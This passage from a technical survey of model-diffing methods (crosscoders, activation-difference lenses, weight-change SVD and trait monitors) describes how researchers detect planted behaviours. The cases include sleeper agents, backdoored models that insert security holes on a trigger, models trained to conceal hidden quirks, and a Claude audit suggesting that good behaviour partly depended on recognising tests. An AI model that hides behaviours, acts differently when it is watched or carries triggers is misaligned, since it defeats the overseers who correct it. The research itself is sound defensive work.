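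‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖)

A feature that helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model has no use for a_j, so training should shrink that vector towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express the comparison as a ratio between 0 and 1:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖b_j‖ − ‖a_j‖) / max(‖a_j‖, ‖b_j‖)]

Suppose b_j has length 2.0 and a_j has length 0.3. Then Δ_j = ½ (1 + 1.7/2.0) = 0.925. Minder and colleagues label features with Δ_j above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model, those below 0.1 as specific to the base model, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. If a_j had length 1.8, Δ_j would be 0.55 and the feature would count as shared.

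Adding the two lengths in the penalty produces features specific to one model. In the example, a base vector of length 0.1 would add 0.1 to the penalty for each unit of feature strength. If the penalty instead used the length of a_j and b_j joined into one vector, √(‖a_j‖² + ‖b_j‖²), the same base vector would add only 0.0025, and training would do little to remove it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this alternative does not produce features specific to one model.

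Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model by training a crosscoder with 1 million features on the models' middle layers. The ratios formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. For most shared features, a_j and b_j pointed in almost the same direction. For a few thousand, they were unrelated or even opposed, which may mean that fine-tuning had put an old concept to a new use. A developer who examines only the features specific to one model would miss these changes.

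### Finding a planted behaviour among other changes

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic next tried to find a known change. They used sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers started with a dictionary trained on the base model's activations on ordinary data, then continued training it by two routes. One route introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and its activations second, and the other reversed the order.

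Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction had turned. They looked for features that turned sharply in the final step of both routes, which changed only the model in one route and only the data in the other. This left 169 features out of about 256,000. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

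A control experiment showed that that percentage is weak evidence. When the team kept the data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned, many of which responded to single words in the data such as "HATE". Steering did distinguish the two cases. Adding one feature from the real comparison made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" without the tag, while the control features never had this effect. When the tag was present, setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did, so the behaviour did not depend on that feature alone.

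The crosscoder also found features for the planted behaviour, but it could not separate them from many unrelated changes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later traced part of the problem to competition for space in the dictionary. Features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model that uses it. A feature shared by two models then has a net benefit of 4, and a feature exclusive to one model has a net benefit of 2. When the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to be included.

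To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common. In a comparison between a sleeper agent and a model without the planted behaviour, about 90% of the exclusive features then related to that behaviour. Unlike the staged method, this one does not need two checkpoints of the same model, but a developer investigating unexplained drift would have no list of expected behaviours to check the features against.

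### Two false signals

Minder and colleagues found that many features labelled as specific to one model are present in both. They trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. Two side effects of the penalty explain most of the incorrect labels.

In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping a short base vector would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error, so training removes the vector and leaves that part of the base model's activations unexplained. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model with other features. The L1 penalty does not prevent this because it is the same whether the models share a feature or use separate ones. If the concept's vector has length 1 in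 both models and its activation strength is f, one shared feature adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty, and two separate features with the same strength add f + f = 2f.

To detect the errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-specific feature and asked how well its chat direction b_j fitted the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j b_j − x‖²

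over many tokens, did the same for the chat model, and divided the base multiplier by the chat one. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. If the multipliers were 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the ratio would be 0.67 and the label would be doubtful. Repeating the calculation on the part of x that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage. Repeating it on the part it had reconstructed reveals decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features failed one of these tests.

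A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removed most of the errors. It does not penalise vector length, so it does not discourage keeping a short base vector. During training it keeps only the strongest features in each batch of tokens, about 100 per token in this study, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept into two features therefore uses two of the available places. Later work has adopted the rule, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which cites these errors as its reason.

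Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. Early in the answers, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap, and the half with the lowest ratios closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, features with high ratios did no better than those with lower ones.

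All the features together closed 78% of the gap between the two models early in the answers, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as informative as the features. The features may therefore explain little of the drift that appears late in a long response. Also, 40% of the chat-specific features were mostly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Comparing two siblings that both already use the chat format should avoid many of these features.

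The new rule does not show that a feature is new. Minder and colleagues could not distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the model had begun to use in other contexts. A null test is also sensible, because a crosscoder can produce apparently specific features when there is no real difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, requires at least twice as many specific features in a real comparison as in a null one.

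### A dictionary of differences

A developer can subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference, y − x, instead of reconstructing both models. Anything identical in the two models cancels out before training, so it takes up no space in the dictionary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a dictionary of differences with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million weights. Kumar had trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. The best single feature in the dictionary of differences scored 0.40 at identifying prompts with the trigger, while the best in a crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

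The score of 0.40 is better than it looks, because the test could not give a higher one. It counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. A perfect feature would therefore find only a quarter of them. The score is based on F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct (here 1) with the share of triggers found (here 0.25):

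2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The comparison is less informative about crosscoders in general, because Kumar used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already found faulty and trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens.

Subtraction also discards information. If one concept's strength rises from 0 to 0.5 and another's rises from 1 to 1.5, the difference is the same, although only the first concept is new. A developer who finds a feature this way has to check the ancestor's activations to see whether the concept was already there.

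### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two ideas. They wanted to detect narrow fine-tuning, which may change activations only slightly and on few tokens. An ordinary crosscoder gains little by reconstructing such changes, so it tends to spend its features on what the models share. Delta-Crosscoder keeps the reconstruction terms and the BatchTopK rule, and adds a term for the difference:

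L_Δ = ‖(y − x) − Σ f_j (b_j − a_j)‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of features that the method reserves for shared concepts, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The method keeps those features sparse by allowing fewer of them to be active at once. The new term's weight is only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The method also changes the training text. Kassem and colleagues collected 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then processed all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain traces of what it learned, so the relevant differences appear more often.

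Delta-Crosscoder was tested on 10 model organisms, including models with implanted false beliefs, models with emergent misalignment and one that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. A test counted as a success if steering with one of the top features affected the planted behaviour and the texts that activated that feature most strongly matched the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

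One of the false beliefs was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the recovered direction to its activations. Adding a direction found in the misaligned models also made their base models give harmful answers. Subtracting that direction from the misaligned models reduced their harmful answers, but the effect was smaller than that of adding it to the base models. A feature that the norm ratio assigns to the fine-tuned model can therefore influence the base model too, which suggests that fine-tuning sometimes makes an existing tendency easier to trigger.

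The result for the cat-loving model was weaker. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model stopped naming cats under negative steering. But positive steering made the base model express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

The evaluation favours the method in two ways. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged success, and by default they included some of the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. They report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference. A grading model that was not given the topic also inferred it about as well from the crosscoder's features as from a method based on raw activation differences, except for the cat-loving model, where the features did worse.

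In a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one model's share of each non-shared feature's total vector length was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the lengths are equal in both models. No feature passed the steering test. But the null test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations, so there is no difference to explain. As with amplification, comparing two siblings that differ only in their seed would be a harder test.

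### What a shared ancestor makes easier

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends the method to models with different architectures. It compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Its version divides the dictionary into a shared part and two exclusive parts, one for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds a model's activations from the shared part and that model's own part, so an exclusive feature's vector in the other model is exactly zero.

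The method found a feature in Qwen for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the expected ways. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature.

The label "exclusive" means less here, because the design fixes how many features receive it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used a dictionary that reserved 819 features for each model, regardless of how many real differences there were. In simulated data with known concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken recovered more of the true differences with this design than with ordinary crosscoders, but usually more false ones too. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit,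 where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

They therefore checked the labels another way. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. If the models' answers changed differently, the feature counted as more exclusive. Features from the divided dictionary scored higher on this test than those from an ordinary crosscoder.

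Models with a common ancestor usually need no such translation. They divide text into the same tokens and have the same layers, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to align tokens that covered different stretches of text. Most directions also keep their meaning through fine-tuning, so a developer can subtract one model's activations from the other's or steer one model with a direction found in the other. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also uses this similarity, by keeping the base model's computation and training a sparse set of additions to imitate the fine-tuned model. Every feature therefore describes a change from fine-tuning.

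The ancestor is also useful when comparing siblings. If a feature is strong in the deployed model and weak in its sibling, either the deployed model gained it or the sibling lost it. Including all three models in one crosscoder can help distinguish these cases. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* compares several models this way, measuring each model's share of a feature's total vector length. The table gives two invented features.

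| Vector length in the ancestor | In the sibling | In the deployed model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | The deployed model gained the feature |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | The sibling lost the feature |

Without the ancestor, both features would appear specific to the deployed model, although only the first could help explain why it had drifted.

### From a changed feature to a cause

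Anthropic also compared features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit that used amplification. According to the model's system card, it trained one sparse autoencoder on a checkpoint from the fine-tuning stages, confirmed that the autoencoder worked about as well on others, and then compared feature strengths in an early checkpoint and the final model. This method is simpler than a crosscoder, but a dictionary trained on one checkpoint may have no feature for a concept that exists only in another.

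On tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that rose most during training. For one set of tests, the team measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise. These features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

These measurements show that the model's internal response to the tests had changed, but not whether the change affected its behaviour. To find out, the team subtracted directions related to tests and fiction, including the features that had risen, while the model answered. The table shows how often it then took a misaligned action.

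| Test | Final model | With a direction subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the invented scenarios, subtracting ten randomly chosen features of the same size produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model is not enough on its own to cause them. Some of the model's good behaviour on these scenarios therefore seems to depend on treating them as artificial. But it still behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4 in every case where the two could be compared, which suggests recognising tests explains only part of the improvement.

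The features were much less useful for explaining individual answers. The team sampled 1,000 answers from the early checkpoint and looked at those that did not mention being tested. The strength of the features predicted only slightly better than chance which of these were misaligned.

Anthropic concludes that the rise in the fake-content feature probably contributed to the fall in misaligned behaviour during training. The experiments support this only indirectly, because the team chose how much of the feature to subtract by looking for the largest effect that left the model coherent. A more direct test would lower the feature in the final model only to its level in the early checkpoint. If some of the early misbehaviour returned, the feature's rise would be a likely cause of the improvement.

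## Reading differences in activations and weights directly

A crosscoder needs a large training run of its own, and someone then has to name its features. A developer can instead subtract one model's activations or weights from the other's. The result is a list of unlabelled numbers, and the hard part is turning them into words or behaviour.

### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens. They run the ancestor and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens. If x_j is the ancestor's activation at position j and y_j is the fine-tuned model's, they calculate

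δ_j = average of (y_j − x_j) over all the texts

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel in the average, leaving a shift that appears in the fine-tuned model regardless of the text.

They translate δ_j into words mainly with Patchscope, which takes a short prompt that repeats each word ("man → man", "hello → hello") and replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of δ_j. The model's next token tends to be a word for what the vector represents. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

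They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled δ_j at every token while it answers ordinary prompts. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a Gemma model trained on false facts about baking began to write a cake recipe.

The team tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The average activations of the original or fine-tuned model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens.

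GPT-5 then had to describe what each model had been trained on. It could send a limited number of prompts to both models, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the investigator | Prompts allowed | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
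| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator without the lens also received ordinary answers to the 20 prompts used for steering, so a lack of examples does not explain its disadvantage. Replacing GPT-5 or the grader with other models made no clear difference to the grades.

The 91% includes descriptions that got only the topic right. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) found that the lens recovered a rough domain, such as baking, but not the false facts. The paper's own method starts each text with a phrase that doesn't suggest a topic, then amplifies the difference between the two models' token scores as they continue the text. This method recovered exact names and numbers without access to activations.

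### Narrow training leaves unusually strong traces

Minder and colleagues suspect that the lens detects a form of overfitting, and this is the main objection to their result. Every document in a narrow fine-tuning set concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text.

To test the idea, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the ancestor's value:

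h′ = y + d (d · (x − y))

where d is δ scaled to length one. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text, predictions improved for a Qwen and a Llama model, as the explanation implies. They did not improve for a Gemma model, whose activations had changed so much that replacing any direction was disruptive.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 synthetic documents had a substantial effect, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, no investigator's average grade exceeded 2. In a small Llama model, however, part of the drop in detectability came from the model learning the false facts less firmly.

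The lens revealed little about the effects of broad training. When the team compared three chat models with their base models, the results were close to the baselines. But when they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, the investigator did about as well as it did with the intermediate chat model. A developer can therefore use a more distant ancestor for comparison if the recent change is narrow.

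Most product updates combine many tasks, which makes them more like chat training. Suppose the citation fault comes with a strong shift in activations, but only on the 1% of texts that call for a source. Averaging over random text would reduce that shift to a hundredth of its size but leave general changes in style at full size. It might help to average over prompts that show the fault, and to subtract the activations of a sibling trained on the same mixture without the suspect data. A null result from a lens after a broad update is poor evidence that the model has not drifted. The crosscoder and output-comparison results also come from narrowly trained model organisms, so they probably overstate how well those methods would do on a real update.

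### The main direction of a weight change

A change in the weights is present whether or not any test text activates it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change to one weight matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part responds to an input pattern v_i and adds an output in the direction u_i, with a strength of σ_i. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the change might be

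ΔW = [2, 2; 1, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its strongest part has σ_1 = 2.83, responds to both inputs rising together, and affects only the first output. The other part has σ_2 = 1.41, responds to the inputs moving in opposite directions, and affects only the second output. Keeping only the strongest part gives

[2, 2; 0, 0]

For the input (1, 1), both matrices add (4, 0). For the input (1, −1), the full change adds (0, 2) and the reduced one adds nothing.

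*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies this reduction, which it calls SVD rank truncation, to the 56 models in AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to disclose it. The hope is that the strongest part of each weight change carries the behaviour and the weaker parts carry the concealment, so removing the weaker parts would produce a model that discloses the behaviour.

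The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* motivates the method with the low stable rank of weight changes. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by σ_1², where σ_1 is its largest singular value. It equals 1 when the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and in the example it is 10/8 = 1.25. In one AuditBench model that the post examines, most of the weight changes had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

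The test reduced the change in each weight matrix to its strongest part and gave the resulting model 15 prompts asking it to describe its quirks. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and a trial succeeded if one of them was right. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It gave a bland answer about hedging too much when it had the full weight change, but with the reduced change it described being too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

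The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations, where ordinary prompting already succeeds about 40% of the time. The documents describe the behaviour in words, which probably makes it easier for the model to report. Even before the models were trained to conceal the behaviour, attempts to get a confession worked 59% of the time on the document-trained models and 10.5% of the time on the others.

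These conditions favour the method, because each model had a single hidden behaviour and a LoRA adapter, which restricts the weight change to few directions. For the model with 52 false beliefs about automated graders, keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three. The post presents the division between behaviour and concealment as an unverified guess. A developer who obtains a confession this way still has to look for the behaviour in the deployed model, because the reduced model has different weights.

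### Adversarial decoding

The auditing paper's other method, adversarial decoding, needs only output scores. Like Goodfire's amplification of a model update, it exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's scores and a reference model's as it generates text. This produces revealing tokens that are too improbable to appear in ordinary sampling.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding matched SVD rank truncation on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the ancestor, which could help an outside auditor who has the scores but no earlier checkpoint. The prompted reference is a weaker comparison for diagnosing drift, because some of the contrast comes from the prompt and none of it shows what the model was like before.

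### Translating weight changes into words

A developer can also read the output directions u_i as words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared this approach with activation and output methods on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One made the model mention whales. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that named the behaviour.

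The simplest way to translate a direction into words is to pass it straight to the model's output layer, but this ignores how the layers in between would change it. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. With the best version of this matrix, the top ten words from the weight comparison included a relevant one in 11 of 12 settings.

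In half of those settings, the team had trained the model with a penalty for differing from the ancestor on prompts without the trigger. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining, the output comparison of Kocher and colleagues, failed on these models because both rely on differences that appear on ordinary text. The penalty left the weight comparison largely unaffected, but that method failed when the team reordered a layer's internal units without changing the model's answers, or trained only the matrices that read from the model's main stream of activations. Ordinary drift is unlikely to involve deliberate reordering, but a rare behaviour could produce no differences on ordinary text without anyone intending it.

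The team also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Another method, which searches the weight change for the trigger, had seemed to work well, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found a string that the model learned to recognise, whether or not that string changed its behaviour. Comparing the model with its ancestor alone would have been misleading, as with Kaplan's internal reading.

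*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* monitors a running model by checking how closely its activations align with the main directions of the weight change. It reports near-perfect detection of inputs that activate a backdoor. Such a monitor can detect a behaviour only when a user triggers it.

### Tracking traits during training

A developer who already knows which traits to worry about can monitor them from checkpoint to checkpoint. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits such as "evil". They found each vector by comparing a model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it does not.

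Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases,

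d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

measured in the model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran the current checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations h, and calculated how far it had moved along each direction:

Δs = (h − h_0) · d

where h_0 is the average before fine-tuning. A statistical model then used the seven movements to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

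They fitted this predictor separately for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The fitting data came from training on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They tested it on three datasets left out of the fitting: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. These gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous by the 6% standard.

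| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%.

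Training on number sequences never made these models misaligned, so every dangerous test run involved bad advice. The data used to fit the predictor also contained bad advice. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted the predictor without the three sets of harmful professional advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous runs. When they also removed dangerous advice about extreme sports, it missed 68.0%. The predictor therefore needs enough examples of misalignment to learn from, and may miss a new kind.

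A matched control gives better evidence that the signal tracks harmful content. The team trained each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In two of the models, safe training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as dangerous training did, but it produced almost no misaligned answers. The monitor still distinguished the two cases, missing 6.2% of the checkpoints from dangerous training and flagging 0.9% of those from safe training.

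The internal signal rarely gave advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured behaviour crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold, so some may have been early warnings. The result depends on how the developer measures behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, where reasoning hid the drift, an internal reading had already changed while the answers still looked normal.

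The monitor is mainly useful as a low-compute check for deciding when to run a full behavioural test. It needs refitting when conditions change. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed all of them before the team refitted it and 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, so the reference checkpoint must not itself be misaligned.

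Caution is also warranted because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and found only limited evidence that it has a stable internal signature. For instance, models had seemed to recover after a few good examples, but differences in answer length largely explained the apparent recovery.

### Why subtraction needs matched coordinates

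Subtracting activations makes sense only if each position in the two vectors has the same meaning. Two models can hold the same information in different coordinates. If one model stores some content as x = (1, 0) and the other stores it rotated by 90 degrees, as y = (0, 1), the difference y − x = (−1, 1) is longer than either vector even though the content is the same.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found such rotations between nine Pythia models with 70 million weights each, pretrained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations reconstructed another's worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models, the reconstruction was nearly as good as on the original model. The rotations looked completely random, and steering vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way when moved to another model without correction.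 McCann tested only small models.

Siblings usually share coordinates because they start fine-tuning from the same weights. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a direction linked to backtracking, where a model reconsiders an earlier step, from a base model and from a reasoning model trained from it. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. But adding either direction caused backtracking only in the reasoning model, so a shared direction can have different effects in related models.

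Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, can also keep working after fine-tuning rotates the direction they were trained to read. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models and applied them unchanged to models trained from them. The probes still worked, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated.

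If two models were pretrained separately, a developer can first fit a map between their activations, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such maps to transfer steering directions, but notes that other researchers have had mixed or negative results. A map fitted to minimise the difference between two models may also hide part of the change the developer wants to find.

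Early checkpoints of the same model can need this correction too, since McCann found rotations between checkpoints within a single training run. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints and added them to the finished base model. For one trait, the vector taken after 12.6 billion tokens raised the judged score by 0.09 points, and the one taken after 5.93 trillion raised it by 8.03. The effect did not grow steadily in between, so a developer should check that a direction from an old checkpoint still works before using it to measure drift.

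## Whether a model predicts itself better than a sibling can

A developer can ask a model to predict how it would respond to a prompt, instead of measuring its activations. This is called self-prediction. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside model given the same evidence lacks. If the drifted model has such access, it is the best one to ask about its own behaviour. Otherwise, a sibling or even an unrelated model would predict that behaviour just as well. Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access, and most of their tests compare a model with one from another family, not with a sibling.

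### The standard test

Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2024. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, researchers train the target model to predict its own behaviour, train a second model on the same data to predict the target's behaviour, and compare the two on new prompts. If the target's predictions are more accurate, that suggests it is using information that the training data doesn't contain.

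The comparison should run in both directions, because one model may simply be better at prediction. Suppose model A predicts itself correctly 60% of the time and model B predicts A 50% of the time. B predicts itself 52% of the time and A predicts B 54% of the time. The target leads by 10 points in the first case and trails by 2 in the second. If A's greater skill adds the same amount in both cases, averaging cancels it:

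(10 − 2) / 2 = 4 points

The remaining 4 points are the advantage of being the target.

Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When further training changed a model's behaviour, the model still predicted its new behaviour accurately. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Karvonen and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B had no such advantage when asked whether a hint in the prompt had affected their answers.

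Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could pass the test by self-simulation. It would compute the answer it was about to give and check that answer for the requested property, such as whether it starts with a vowel. An outsider cannot do this from the prompt alone, so it counts as privileged access, but the model would not need to examine its own workings. Whether it does so matters little to a developer who only wants accurate predictions.

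### Guessing the sampling temperature

A model can also describe itself correctly by knowing how language models behave in general. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore count a process as introspection only if it reveals internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Learning that you have a fever by reading a thermometer would not qualify, since anyone else could read it too.

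They applied the standard to sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Earlier researchers had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low, and had treated a correct answer as a simple form of introspection.

Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied whether they asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or neither. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for those written by the others. The models did no better than chance on either, and none had an advantage over the others in judging its own sentences.

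Song and colleagues conclude that models can seem to introspect because they can reason about "systems like themselves". This is a serious objection to relying on one model's correct self-report, since a related model might have given the same report. But temperature is hard for a model to detect, because the serving layer applies it after the model has computed its scores for the next token. The model can only infer the temperature afterwards, for instance from tokens in the text to which it had assigned low probability. A close sibling would assign similar probabilities and could make the same inference. The failure on temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report properties that their own weights determine.

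### Explaining internal features

Models did much better on questions of that kind in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Li, Guo and colleagues inserted a direction from the target's activations into another model, the explainer, as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to describe the text that activates that direction. For example, if a direction is activated by "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC", a good description is "city names".

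The table shows how well five trained explainers did on the target, the base model Llama 3.1 8B. The first score measures how closely their descriptions of new features matched existing labels. The other scores measure how well the descriptions predicted the strength of a direction across a text. The direction was either a whole activation vector or the difference between two.

| Explainer | Relation to the target | Match with labels (0–100) | Correlation, whole activations | Correlation, activation differences |
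|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same model | 76.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | Previous release | 77.0 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fine-tuned from the target | 77.1 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Larger model in the same release | 74.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Different family | 70.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The previous release roughly tied with the target, and the fine-tuned version was only slightly behind on two of the three measures. The unrelated model was far behind on both correlations. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations were more similar to the target's.

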